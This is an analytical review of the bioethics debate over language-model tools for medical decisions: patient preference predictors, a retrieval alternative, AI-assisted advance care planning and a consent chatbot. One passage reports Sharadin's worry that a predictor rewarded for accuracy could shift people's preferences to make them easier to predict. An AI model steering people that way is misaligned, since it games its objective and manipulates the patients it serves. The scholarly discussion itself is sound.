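Starke and Jox (2024) argue in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* that whoever decides for S must understand the reasoning behind her preferences and apply it to the decision. This requires the kind of knowledge people gain through a relationship with her. A model without it might produce the correct answer by chance. They also argue that only an autonomous being can fully respect another's autonomy, because respect requires one person to recognise another as a person, and a language model has no consciousness or free will. They think keeping a relative in charge would not help, because relatives would be unable to disregard a model known to be more accurate than they are.

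Earp and colleagues had already answered a similar objection to the PPP in their 2024 proposal, with the example of a relative who knows from a recent conversation what the patient would want, but not why. Few people would call it disrespectful for the relative to pass this on. Their 2026 paper, which replies directly to Starke and Jox, describes a grandfather who would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of recovering his full mental and emotional capacities. His family can act on this preference without knowing his reasons. He may not be able to explain them himself, since many patients struggle to do so when clinicians ask. Requiring a P4 to grasp his reasons would therefore hold it to a higher standard than his family or even the grandfather himself.

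The same paper separates two meanings of "understand". A P4 probably cannot have a conscious sense of how things fit together, but some theorists think a computer can handle a line of reasoning competently. Earp and colleagues doubt that a P4 needs either kind of understanding to improve on current practice, because it is only meant to provide information about the patient's preferences and values.

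That shows that an acceptable answer need not always come from someone who knows the patient's reasons. Whether a person must make the decision is a separate question, but the P4 proposal would meet that requirement because the family and clinicians decide. Starke and Jox's second argument therefore depends on their prediction that relatives would not really be free to disagree, which researchers can test.

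The demand for equal standards also counts against the P4 in one respect. Starke and Jox point out that nobody would rely on a relative whose view on life support depended on how the doctor phrased the question. Language models sometimes give answers that vary in this way, and a P4 whose answer about tube feeding changed with the wording should be disqualified for the same reason.

### Whether anyone can exercise S's autonomy for her

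The bioethicist Marco Annoni makes a more basic objection in *It is not about autonomy* (2024). He argues that a family cannot meaningfully respect the autonomy of a patient who has lost capacity by using a P4 to work out what she would choose, because autonomy is about first-person decisions. S exercised her autonomy when she decided whom to marry. If her family now picks the treatment she would have picked, they satisfy a preference of hers, but she has not decided anything.

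Annoni supports this with a case about a patient who has capacity. Suppose her doctor reasonably believes she would be glad to receive a placebo, and gives her one without telling her. Most people would say that he deceived her and took the decision away from her. But if acting on a patient's values is enough to respect her autonomy, the doctor has respected hers. Annoni therefore thinks that extending autonomy beyond a patient's own decisions would help justify practices that medicine rightly forbids.

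Earp and colleagues reply that respect requires different things in the two situations. The woman who received the placebo could have decided for herself. Her actual choice has priority over anyone's estimate of her values, and deceiving her undermines that choice. S cannot choose, so respecting her autonomy means looking first to any directive she left and then to her values. They add that they were referring to the autonomy S used to have and never claimed that she retains any now.

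They also argue that Annoni's standard, which they quote as "explicit, first-person, actual and specific consent", would rule out practices that most bioethicists accept. Their examples are broad consent to the use of donated tissue in future research, repeat prescriptions for chronic illness, emergency treatment of unconscious patients, and advance directives, which cannot foresee every situation.

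The reply to the placebo case seems right, because a consideration can matter when a patient has said nothing and still be overridden by what she says. The list of accepted practices is less convincing. In the first three, others rely on something the patient did: she wrote the directive, agreed to the research or accepted the original prescription. The emergency patient did nothing, but doctors can justify treating him by his interests alone. Someone could therefore relax Annoni's demand for specific consent and still insist that respect for autonomy requires some act of this kind by the patient, and S's emails to her friends were not such acts.

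Funer and Hempeler make a similar distinction, drawn from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. On this view, a directive is "performative, not merely evidentiary". It resembles a will, which leaves a house to someone as well as providing evidence that the writer wanted them to have it. A preference inferred from a patient's messages has less moral weight, however accurate the inference, because she never deliberately chose anything. Earp and colleagues also rank directives above inferred values. They still disagree with Annoni about whether acting on inferred values is a weaker way of respecting autonomy or does something else.

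Annoni does not oppose the P4. In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, he suggests that a better justification for it than autonomy is that such tools could honour a patient's unique identity and relieve her surrogates of some of their burden. Earp and colleagues accept both aims but think that the P4 also serves autonomy. Annoni returned to the limits of the P4 in *Autonomy, self-determination and substitute judgement* (2025), published in the same issue of the journal as Earp and colleagues' reply.

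The choice of justification could change decisions. A man with advanced dementia might enjoy his meals and his garden, while his old emails suggest that he would have refused antibiotics in this condition. If a prediction based on those emails carries the authority of his former autonomy, the case for letting an infection kill him is strong. If it only helps to honour who he was, his family can weigh it against the pleasure he takes in life now. Relief for surrogates could not justify the tool by itself, because a false prediction might comfort a family as much as a true one. Annoni's alternative therefore depends mostly on honouring the patient's identity, which would require a P4 to be accurate.

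### Patients who object to the method

People also have process preferences, and Mainz argues that an accurate predictor can violate them. In his example, Adam has not spoken to his mother for years and feels strongly that she should have no say in his treatment if he loses capacity. He then has a severe brain haemorrhage. His mother is convinced that he would refuse life support, but the rest of the family is convinced that he would want it. His mother is right, though he never told anyone. If the doctors exclude her, as Adam wanted, the other relatives will keep him alive against his wishes. Mainz thinks letting her take part would be even worse, and sees no principled reason to rank preferences about treatment above preferences about the process.

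The example shows that the two kinds of preference can conflict when relatives decide, but it is an odd argument against a predictor. An accurate predictor would let the doctors exclude Adam's mother and still stop life support, satisfying both of his wishes. The objection applies only if Adam also objected to the predictor. Some people do object, and Mainz cites a survey in which about 15% of respondents did not want the PPP used for them. O'Neil, another critic whom Earp and colleagues discuss, holds that a prediction should rely only on information that the patient would consider relevant to her preferences, or at least would not reject as inappropriate. A patient could accept a P4 trained on her answers to a health questionnaire but be appalled by one trained on her messages to her husband.

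Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler would not count a patient's wish about how her treatment is chosen as a question of autonomy. They imagine a patient who did not want anyone to consider her birthplace when deciding for her. The PPP has a 75% chance of predicting the treatment she would want if it uses her birthplace, and a 55% chance if it does not. They argue that using it better respects her autonomy, because the treatment becomes part of her life, while her surrogate's reasons for choosing it do not. Her wish about the method still counts, but as a separate consideration. This argument is plausible for a birthplace but less so for a P4, because having a hospital feed her private messages into a model is something that happens to the patient, and she may care about it as much as about the treatment.

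Earp and colleagues reply that the P4 would be voluntary, so choosing whether to have one would be an act of self-determination. This is a good answer for people who are asked before they lose capacity. For everyone else, a surrogate's permission is a poor substitute, because the patient may have objected to that surrogate. Adam's mother, for example, would give that permission if she were his legal next of kin.

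A predictor could estimate whether such a patient would have wanted it used, but Mainz argues that this leads to a regress. The best way to find out whether Adam would have accepted the PPP may be to run the PPP, and the best way to find out whether he would have accepted that may be to run it again. The regress ends once Adam has told someone what he wants. Mainz still recommends keeping the PPP, because relying on best interests alone would ignore patients' preferences altogether. He also recommends finding better ways to take process preferences into account.

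How much this matters depends partly on how many people would put the process first. Earp and colleagues suggest that few would, reporting that 21.8% still prioritise their family's involvement after learning that surrogates often do not know what patients want. They credit the figure to Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler, who presented no data of their own and described the finding differently. Jardas and colleagues write that 21.8% prioritise keeping the family involved when the family does not know the patient's preferences, but do not say that respondents were told how often surrogates are wrong.

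The difference matters because someone can believe that relatives generally guess badly and still be sure that her own would not. The figure is also only about relatives, so it does not measure how many people would object to an algorithm or to the use of their emails. It does suggest that many people want their family to decide largely because they expect their family to know what they would want. Even so, roughly one person in five is too large a minority for a hospital to ignore.

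### Living by one's own commitments

In *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, Daus (2025) worries about how the P4 might affect people before they lose capacity. He argues that autonomy is valuable partly because it lets people work out which of their preferences matter most and live accordingly, which he calls living integrally. Drawing on existentialist philosophy, he adds that facing death helps people do this by reminding them that their time is limited. Someone who expects a model to work out her wishes may never ask herself what she would want at the end of her life, and her relatives may avoid the question too if they can leave it to the model. Even an accurate prediction could therefore leave both her and her relatives with less of the integrity that helps make autonomy valuable.

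Whether this would happen probably depends on the model's design. A patient doesn't have to do anything for a model that only reads her old emails, but one that interviews her about her medical values, or drafts a directive for her to correct, could lead her to think about death for the first time. The low completion rates for directives suggest that many people already avoid the subject. Daus's argument is harder to accept when applied to relatives. Facing the death of someone they love may deepen their lives, but at least a third of surrogates suffer a lasting burden from making these decisions, and it would be harsh to withhold useful information from them for the sake of their integrity.

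### When a relative and a model are both right

Suppose Ruth, who is 74, has had a severe stroke. Her doctors want to know whether she would accept a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe through which a machine could help her breathe for months or years. Her brother and a P4 trained on her letters both correctly predict that she would refuse. Since both are correct, any difference in how well they respect her autonomy must come from how they reached the answer.

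The patient's brother might correctly predict that she would not want a tracheostomy only because he would hate one himself and assumes that she would too. He would then be right by luck, and Starke and Jox are justified in thinking that this falls short of respecting her autonomy. But the fault lies in the brother's reasoning, and a P4 that had performed well in tests on many people would have a better basis for its answer than he does.

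Perhaps instead he worked out her wishes from 70 years of knowing her. The model did something similar, since it also inferred them from her past. He may understand why she would refuse, and she may have wanted him to decide. These are real advantages over the model, but Ruth would keep both if he read its prediction and then decided for himself. On Annoni's view, neither he nor the model has exercised her autonomy, because she decided nothing in either case.

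Suppose that Ruth told her brother last spring, "Never let them do that to me," and refused to discuss it further, so he has no idea why. If respect required him to understand her reasons, he would do no better than the model, yet most people would trust this answer more than either of the others. Earp and colleagues use a case like this to defend the P4, and it does show that respect doesn't require understanding. But the brother's answer is so good because Ruth gave him an instruction. He is passing on her decision, while the model is estimating what she would have decided. The case therefore supports Annoni's distinction, at least in the looser form that requires only some act by the patient, which could also be writing a letter with the same instruction.

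The estimate may still be useful. If Ruth had told nobody what she wanted, her brother would have to infer it with or without a model, and he would have good reason to prefer an accurate inference.

### Patients who have never been autonomous

The idea of former autonomy is hard to apply to many children, because they have never had the capacity to make a serious medical decision. In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) consider the P5, a hypothetical paediatric version of the P4 that would predict what a child will want when she is older. All three also helped write the original P4 proposal.

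The main example, based on a British case from 2008, is Hannah, who is 12. She had leukaemia at the age of four, and the chemotherapy damaged her heart. Her doctors recommend a heart transplant and expect her to die within months without one. Hannah understands this, but she wants to go home with palliative care and says she will not change her mind. The real Hannah did change her mind and had the transplant, and at 18 she said she was glad.

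Wilkinson and colleagues argue that even if a P5 had correctly predicted this, its prediction would not justify operating at once in the way that a P4's prediction might justify stopping S's feeding. An adult with capacity has a stake in what happens to her later and hopes that others will respect her wishes if she loses capacity. This gives her a plausible right to decide for her later self. The adult Hannah does not exist yet, so she cannot have authority over the child. Whether she ever exists may also depend on someone overruling the child, so they argue that it would be incoherent to justify overruling the child by appealing to the adult's authority.

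A predicted future preference therefore cannot support substituted judgment in the sense used for adults. It can still help people judge Hannah's best interests, because it is evidence about what she will value and whether she will regret the decision. Parents and doctors would weigh it with everything else and could reject it if, for example, the P5 predicted that a child would grow up to distrust vaccines.

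This also matters for the debate about adults, because a P5 could be as accurate as a P4 and still lack the authority that the P4's proponents claim for it. That authority therefore cannot come from accuracy. On the proponents' own account, it comes from S having held her values while she could decide for herself. This goes beyond the satisfaction of preferences that Annoni criticises but falls short of the act of choice he requires.

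The change of standard also removes the usual benchmark, which is the accuracy of surrogates. A P4 that was right 80% of the time would improve on surrogates, who are right about 68% of the time. But nobody currently makes decisions for children by predicting their adult preferences, so it is hard to say whether such a P4 would be better than a careful judgment of Hannah's interests by her parents and doctors.

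Researchers would have to wait years to check a P5's predictions, and the treatment could influence the result. A choice may be self-reinforcing, because a young person builds her identity around it, or self-negating, because she comes to regret whichever option she took. Being free to refuse may have helped the real Hannah change her mind, and a forced operation might have left her opposed to it for life. The evidence is also skewed, because only children who survive can later say whether they approve of what was done.

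Wilkinson and colleagues think a P5 is most promising for adolescents who do not have full capacity yet but will probably gain it. For children who will never have capacity, they think a P5 is probably inappropriate, because these children will never become autonomous adults whose views could confirm the prediction. For adolescents who already have capacity, the case for a P5 depends on whether they have the same right as adults to make a choice they will regret. If they do, even a certain prediction of regret would not justify overruling them.

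Showing the prediction to the adolescent herself would be a less controversial use. Unlike S, Hannah could ask what it was based on, decide that it was wrong about her, or find that it made her less sure.

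## The case for using the patient's own words instead of a prediction

Hannah could question a prediction about herself, but S's husband and parents would have to do it for her. Several critics think the family would manage better by reading S's emails than by relying on a model's estimate of what she would want. These critics mostly agree with the P4's proponents that a patient's own words are good evidence, but they doubt that fine-tuning a language model is a sensible way to use them. Some would rather put the effort into getting people to state their wishes in advance.

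### Predicting text and predicting choices

In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable* (2024), Sharadin sets aside his earlier worry about statistics and asks whether the method would work. Earp and colleagues had reasoned that because language models make predictions, they should be able to predict medical preferences if given enough good data. Sharadin replies that climate models also make predictions, and nobody expects them to predict medical preferences, however much data they receive. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and he sees no reason to expect that skill to carry over to predicting what someone would choose.

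The comparison is a little unfair, because people often write about their wishes and their reasons, while climate data contain nothing about what people want. Developers can also train models on choices written out as text. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a project that fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model on 10 million choices, made by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The versions of the P4 that use questionnaires or choice experiments would train on choices in the same way. Sharadin's doubt applies much more to a P4 trained on old emails, which is the only version available for a patient who never prepared a P4 in advance.

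His other technical worry is that a model's answer can change substantially with features of the user's question, or prompt, that should make no difference, such as politeness and punctuation. In one study he cites, models were more likely to give inaccurate information when the question suggested that the user was uneducated. A wording that works for one model may fail for another, and fine-tuning can change which wordings work. This is a particular problem for the P4 because each patient would have a separately fine-tuned model, so a prompt tested on one patient's model might not be reliable on the next.

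Earp and colleagues suggest testing prompts and using techniques such as ensembling, which combines the answers to several wordings of a question. They add that the framing of a question sways people too. Combining answers should make a P4 more consistent, but a consistent model can still be wrong about the patient.

### A dilemma for the P4

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, starts from two aims of a P4: its answer should match what the patient would have chosen, and it should be based on evidence about her own values rather than statistics about other people. She can get both, Marchegiani argues, only if her records contain relevant evidence. If they do, her family can read that evidence and the P4 is unnecessary. If they don't, the model fills the gap with general patterns from its original training, much as the PPP relies on other people's answers. The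 PPP is at least openly statistical, whereas a P4 is presented as having learned from the patient, and nobody can tell from a given answer whether it did.

The main example is Alice, who is unconscious with brain damage after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed for the rest of her life. She left no directive. Marchegiani considers three versions of her records.

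In the first version, Alice discussed a right-to-die case with a close friend a month before the crash, and said she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and dependent on a machine. The P4 correctly predicts that she would not want life support. But anyone who found the conversation could have concluded the same, and would also have seen that it was recent, serious and with someone she trusted.

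In the second case, Alice never wrote about illness, death, religion or anything similar. The P4 still produces an answer, perhaps that she wants to stay on life support, and the answer sounds as confident as before.

Marchegiani thinks the third version is the most realistic. For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that taught that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin, and she often repeated this to her family and in public posts. Recently she told a close friend she was having doubts, but she kept giving her family the old view because she feared their judgment. A model trained on all of this would tend to repeat the view that appears most often.

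### Forty old statements and four recent ones

A toy example with invented numbers shows how strong this tendency could be. Suppose Alice's records contain 40 old statements in favour of life support and 4 recent ones against it, all of the same length. Suppose also that the model learns nothing about when she made them or to whom. The probability of "in favour" that gives the lowest training loss is then simply the weighted share of statements in favour:

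p = 40 / (40 + 4k)

Here k is the number of times the training software goes through each recent statement for every time it goes through an old one. Earp and colleagues suggested extra passes, or epochs, for the more important material. When k is 1, all statements are treated alike and the model gives a 91% chance that Alice would want life support. The figure is still 67% when k is 5, and it falls to 50% when k is 10 and 33% when k is 20.

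The developer's choice of k therefore determines the answer. To choose it sensibly, the developer would have to read the statements and decide how much a recent doubt should count against decades of settled belief, which is the judgment Alice's family ought to be making. As Marchegiani points out, anyone who already knows which material matters can look at it directly. Earp and colleagues' rule of thumb is to give more weight to medical records and personal messages than to social media. That would not help here, because Alice spoke privately to both her family and her friend.

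### Evidence that falls between the two cases

The argument is good, but fine-tuning can preserve more context than it suggests. Marchegiani says training strips away dates, addressees and circumstances. A developer can keep much of this information by putting the date and recipient at the top of every message in the training text. The model could then learn that Alice wrote one thing to her mother ten years ago and another to her friend this spring.

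Keeping the dates would solve only part of the problem. A model that had learned how Alice wrote to different people would give different answers depending on the recipient. The clinician would have to specify a recipient or not know which one the answer reflected. Choosing the friend assumes that Alice was honest with her friend and guarded with her family. That is probably right, but people can only judge it by reading the messages.

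A more serious gap in the dilemma is that evidence can be spread thinly across someone's records. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Alice never mentioned life support, but her records contain five clues, each twice as likely to come from someone who would refuse it as from someone who would accept it. If the odds start out even and the clues are independent, one clue makes the odds 2 to 1 that she would refuse, and all five make them 32 to 1, or about 97%. Real clues overlap, since several may reflect the same trait, such as valuing her independence. The true figure would therefore be much lower, but her records as a whole could still be stronger evidence than any single passage.

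"Twice as likely" is a statistic about other people, as Marchegiani might object, but relatives rely on the same kind of knowledge. A sister who infers from Alice's hatred of hospitals that Alice would refuse a ventilator is also assuming that the two attitudes usually go together.

It is unclear whether models can combine weak clues reliably. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 simulated users, who mostly revealed their preferences indirectly while asking a chatbot for help with everyday tasks. The models had to pick the response that suited the user from four plausible ones. Leading models at the time were right in 37–48% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. A much smaller model trained for this kind of reasoning reached 53%, and 55% when it worked from a short written summary it kept of each user. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores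 are dated.

The errors matter more for the P4. Accuracy fell when a user's preferences went against the stereotype for someone of their background, and when a model had to separate the user's preferences from someone else's. Jiang and colleagues interpret this pattern as reliance on what is typical of the population, which is what Marchegiani fears. The errors occurred even though the models had access to the user's own conversations. The training that helped taught a general skill of reading people's histories. It did not produce a separate model for each person, so it supports inferring preferences from records more than it supports the P4's method.

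### Whether the records fit in a prompt

Proponents of the P4 often cite the Stanford and Google DeepMind simulations of 1,052 people. Marchegiani objects that the researchers did not fine-tune a model. They put each person's interview transcript into the model's input, and Marchegiani argues that this would not work for a P4 because years of messages would exceed the input limits of current models.

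That is no longer generally true. Half a million words of email come to roughly 670,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, and leading models have accepted about a million since 2025. But a model may not make good use of everything it can take in. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested how well models followed a user's preferences as the conversation history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens, and performance dropped clearly. Even at the same total length, performance was lower when unrelated conversations separated the preference from the final question. That is a good reason to select the relevant passages first, though not the one Marchegiani gives.

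The accuracy of those simulations is also easy to overstate. Marchegiani writes that they inferred preferences correctly 84% of the time. But as Earp and colleagues explain, the score of about 85% is relative to how consistently the real people answered the same questions two weeks later. According to *Synthetic Personalities*, the researchers divided each simulation's accuracy by that person's own consistency. If people repeated 80% of their answers, a score of 85% would mean the simulation got 68% right. Earp and colleagues also say that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but the figure usually given for surrogates, which is also 68%, isn't adjusted for consistency.

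### Fine-tuning compared with retrieval

*Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) tests the two methods on seven tasks, such as rating products and writing email subject lines as a particular person would. These tasks are much more trivial than choosing medical treatment. On average, training a separate adapter on each user's data, which is close to what a P4 would involve, improved results by 1.07% over a model given no information about the user. Retrieving some of the user's past texts and adding them to the prompt improved results by 14.92%, and doing both improved them by 15.98%.

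Fine-tuning worked better for users with more data, and worked best on a private set of emails that was unlikely to be in the base model's training data. Both findings are somewhat encouraging for a P4 trained on a large personal archive. But Salemi and Zamani attribute the weak overall result largely to how little data each user had, and most patients have written very little about medical treatment.

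In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), a fine-tuned model without retrieval beat an ordinary model with it by 3 to 19 percentage points on six of seven tasks. That seems to count against relying on the patient's own words, but the adapters learned each task from other users' data, so they contained nothing about the person being predicted. The seventh task was to guess which of two papers a researcher had cited, and the only useful evidence was the researcher's own past work. Fine-tuning alone scored 53.6% and retrieval alone 54.9%, both barely above chance, while the two together scored 71.6%. Predicting S's wishes resembles this task more than the others, because the answer depends on her and not on how people generally do the task.

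Two further papers differ on how much personal detail survives when developers compress it. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) found that retrieving a user's past items word for word worked very well, because it keeps details that a summary of the person loses. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) adapted a model's parameters to each user's earlier preferences, then also gave the model the original examples. This hardly changed its accuracy, which suggests that the parameters had already captured the useful information in those examples.

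These results make fine-tuning on one patient's archive a poor first choice. If a model does make a prediction, it would probably do better with the relevant passages from the archive in its prompt, perhaps after general training in how to reason from such passages. The family could then read the same passages, which answers much of Marchegiani's complaint about transparency, although the model's stated reason might still not be what drove its prediction.

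### The Patient Preference Retriever

Marchegiani proposes replacing the prediction with a Patient Preference Retriever, which would find what the patient wrote and show it to her family and clinicians for them to interpret.

The developer first gathers the patient's records and divides them into short passages, each with its date, its source and a link to the original. An embedding model then converts every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a decision comes up, the clinician types in a question. A language model rewrites it as two opposite statements, such as "I want to be kept alive with severe brain damage" and "I do not want to be kept alive with severe brain damage", and the embedding model converts these too. The software then looks for the passages closest to each statement. A common measure of closeness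 is cosine similarity:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

where q is the vector for the statement, d is the vector for a passage, q · d is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Because the comparison uses meaning and not exact words, a search about life support could find a remark about being "hooked up to machines".

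The family would see the closest passages quoted word for word in two lists, one for treatment and one against. In Marchegiani's sample, the list against treatment includes an email Alice sent her sister in July 2021 saying that life on machines is not living. The list for treatment includes a message she sent her partner during an illness scare about not wanting to leave her children alone.

The Retriever would avoid inventing a view for Alice, but it would still have to interpret her records. The sample counts her registration as an organ donor as evidence against life support, and an email calling her faith a big part of who she is as evidence for it. Neither inference is obvious. For example, someone can want to donate her organs after death and also want every chance of survival. Vector search also often fails to distinguish a statement from its opposite, because the two share a subject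 and most of their words, so sorting the evidence for and against life support would largely depend on a language model's judgment.

Showing two lists could also distort the evidence. If the software displayed the five closest passages on each side, Alice's 40 statements in favour and 4 against would appear as five and four, and she would look almost evenly divided. Displaying the totals would correct this. The search would also return passages when none were relevant, unless the developer set a minimum similarity. Marchegiani accepts that the Retriever might show unrelated passages or miss important ones, but thinks families could cope with this if the software warned them.

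Marchegiani acknowledges two larger drawbacks, one of which is the loss of privacy. A P4 might hint at a patient's affair or sexual orientation, but the Retriever could show her family the actual messages. Much of the material would also come from conversations with people who never agreed to have them read. It would help if an impartial reviewer with a duty of confidentiality checked the excerpts first, but that would mean another stranger reading them.

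The Retriever may also leave families undecided. The P4 would give Alice's family one answer, while the Retriever might give them many contradictory quotations. Marchegiani counts this as a strength, because the contradictions are real and a single answer would hide them. This is convincing as a point about honesty, but surrogates find their role easier when they know what the patient wanted, and one who has just read six conflicting quotations may feel worse than before. Marchegiani replies that the purpose is to put families in the best position to decide, and that nobody can remove the burden entirely.

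The Retriever might also find something that a P4 would merge into its general picture of the patient, such as a long exchange in which she made up her mind about a treatment and said so. Marchegiani thinks such an exchange could count as an act of self-determination, which would answer much of Annoni's objection.

Marchegiani concedes in a note that the P4's accuracy is an empirical question, but wants researchers to compare it with the Retriever as well as with unaided surrogates. Marchegiani thinks the P4 would have to do better by a significant margin to make up for the loss of transparency. The Retriever gives no answer that researchers could mark right or wrong, so they could randomly assign surrogates to see the Retriever's excerpts, a P4's prediction, both or neither, and check how often each group predicted the patient's own answer.

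### Asking people while they can still answer

The most reliable way to get the patient's own words is to ask for them. The bioethicist Heidi Mertes argues that gathering enough data for an accurate P4 would take more effort than helping people write advance directives, which she sees as a simpler tool that would do the job. Marchegiani agrees that if patients have to prepare material in advance, they should prepare a directive. This argument applies to the P4 versions that rely on questionnaires, but it is weaker than it looks because a patient can answer only so many questions. If she would accept tube feeding with a 10% chance of recovery and refuse it with a 1% chance, somebody still has to work out what she would want at 4%.

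Funer and Hempeler add that a directive is direct evidence of a preference the patient actually formed, while a prediction is only an inference about one. They want at least as much effort to go into digital tools for advance care planning as into predictors, which they do not oppose. Many of these planning tools address the failures that leave directives unwritten, lost or unusable. Registries and shared health records let clinicians find a directive made elsewhere. Templates can flag contradictions before the patient signs, and automatic alerts can remind a doctor to discuss advance care planning. Existing tools vary in quality, and one review they cite found American planning apps "limited in both quality and scope".

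Language models could add follow-up questions, which a form cannot. For *PreCare*, Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025) watched planning consultations at a hospital in Taiwan, then built a website with three AI assistants. The first interviews users about their values, the second answers medical questions from material that doctors have checked, and the third goes through the consequences of each option, including the cost and the work for relatives. A social worker told them about someone who had said nothing during a consultation and then signed up for every treatment. The family was shocked and kept asking questions, and learned that the person wanted to die with dignity. The patient then had to draw up and sign a new document. The story suggests that a signed directive can be a poor record of what someone wants, although it also shows how much influence a family can have.

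In a comparison with 12 people, the site did significantly better with the assistants than without them on exploring values, knowledge and confidence in the decision, and 92% preferred the version with assistants. The study was far too small, and too short, to show whether the resulting directives would change anyone's care.

The P4 could also be used to draft directives. Once the patient had corrected and signed the draft, it would be her own decision, so Annoni's objection would not apply. The model would not need to be especially accurate as long as she read the draft carefully.

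The draft risks changing her mind. Sharadin compares a P4 to software that recommends videos. If developers reward a system only for correct predictions, it can improve its score by making people's preferences easier to predict. This matters a good deal for someone approving a draft, but little for S, who can no longer be influenced.

In the workshops run by Sim and colleagues, participants made their own choice in each scenario before seeing the AI's recommendation. They later endorsed 65 of the 75 recommendations (the 86.7% agreement), but only 56 (75%) had matched their original choice. In the other nine they endorsed, the AI had recommended the opposite and the participants changed their minds. Perhaps the AI's reasons helped them see what they really wanted. One participant said the AI had found words for feelings she could not express, and another felt that "the bot was training me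 to do the ACP [advance care planning] properly". Or perhaps they were swayed by a fluent argument about a question they had only just begun to think about. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, and a later meeting without the AI would have been a useful check. Until someone does that, it would be sensible to have people write down their own view before they see a draft.

### How much planning has achieved

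Earp and colleagues reply to Mertes that health systems have promoted directives for decades with limited success. They cite a research summary by Morrison and colleagues that found no evidence that advance care planning influences decisions at the end of life, makes care more likely to match patients' goals, or improves how patients and families rate that care. The summary also found no link between planning and later hospital admissions or intensive care. Funer and Hempeler cite other work that credits planning with preventing unwanted treatment, but call the record mixed. They blame low uptake, shallow reflection and bad timing, and hope that better tools will help with all three. Such tools may help, but software alone will not overcome the taboo on talking about death.

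Sharadin would address low uptake with strong incentives, such as requiring people to complete a directive before they can receive publicly subsidised non-emergency care. This would produce more directives, but many might be written carelessly by people who only wanted to qualify for treatment. A careless directive could be worse than none because it takes priority over everything else the family knows.

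The findings about planning should worry the P4's proponents as well. If care does not change when patients have recorded their wishes, it may not change when a model estimates them. That depends on why planning fails. If documents are missing, vague or out of date, a predictor or a Retriever that addresses the actual decision might succeed where a form did not. But if clinicians and families have the information and act on other considerations, neither tool will make much difference.

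Better planning would probably not have reached S in time. At 26, she was unlikely to trigger an alert based on age or diagnosis. Her family would still have only what she happened to write, and it would still be unclear whether they may read it.

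## The dispute over letting a language model take consent

Unlike S, most people who are about to have an operation can speak for themselves, and the usual worry is whether anyone has explained the operation well enough for their agreement to mean much. In *Consent-GPT*, Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023) considered handing much of that explanation to a language model. Jemima Allen, Brian Earp and Dominic Wilkinson, three of the paper's four authors, also worked on the P4. Consent-GPT was a hypothetical phone app, and at the time nobody outside research had a language model designed for this job.

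The paper compares the app with the junior doctor who would otherwise explain the operation. Consent for surgery usually has two stages. First, the patient and the surgeon discuss the options and what matters to her, and she decides in principle to have the operation. Later, someone goes through the details with her and she signs the form. Surgeons often delegate this second stage, which Allen and colleagues call procedural consent.

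Junior doctors often take consent badly. In a survey of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90% had taken consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. Among Irish surgical interns, 57% said that no senior doctor had ever formally explained the procedure to them, and 73.3% had always taken consent unsupervised. These figures are self-reported, so they are unlikely to overstate the problem. Surgeons don't set a very high standard either. They disagree widely about which risks they have to mention, and Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, cite a survey of 550 British surgeons in which 49% finished the discussion in ten minutes or less. Many patients sign the consent form on the morning of the operation.

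### Jane's operation

The paper's example is Jane, a mother of three who wants a tubal ligation, an operation that blocks, ties or cuts the fallopian tubes to prevent pregnancy. She and her doctor have already discussed contraception and chosen a permanent method. The doctor then gives her a link to the app, which she can use at home whenever she likes in the weeks before surgery.

In published excerpts from a demonstration, the chatbot explained that the surgeon would reach the tubes through a small cut in the abdomen, that Jane should regard the result as irreversible, and that the operation fails less than 1% of the time. It listed risks such as infection, bleeding and damage to nearby organs, and alternatives including a vasectomy for her partner and reversible contraception.

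Jane then told the chatbot that the operation sounded invasive and risky, but that she did not want to upset her partner. It replied that the decision should be primarily about her, and suggested talking to her partner, her doctor or a counsellor.

Afterwards the app sends a transcript to Jane and her doctor and adds it to her medical records. It refers any concerns it cannot deal with to the doctor, who may arrange to see Jane before the operation. On the day, the doctor goes over what the app told her and confirms that she wants to go ahead. In the paper, this conversation is expected to be brief.

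Jane's remark about her partner is the kind that should bring in a clinician early, because a woman who accepts sterilisation to keep the peace at home may not be choosing freely. The chatbot's advice was sensible, but it left Jane to raise the matter herself. A surgeon who skimmed the transcript that morning could easily miss her remark.

*Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) describes a workflow that handles this better. The software writes the doctor a report of the patient's questions and concerns, and flags any sign, stated or implied, that she lacks understanding, capacity or freedom to choose. The doctor reads it, talks to her about whatever still needs attention, and only then obtains her final consent. In Jane's case, the report should prompt the doctor to call her, without her partner listening, well before the day of surgery. But a doctor who reads only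 the report will never learn of a worry that the software left out.

### What the model would and would not take over

"Taking consent" covers three tasks: informing the patient, assessing whether she has capacity and is choosing voluntarily, and obtaining her authorisation for the surgeon to operate.

Allen and colleagues would delegate most of the first task to the app, which would explain the procedure, answer questions and keep the record. It could ask follow-up questions to check that the patient was paying attention and had understood. A surgeon who doubted her understanding would still have to assess it.

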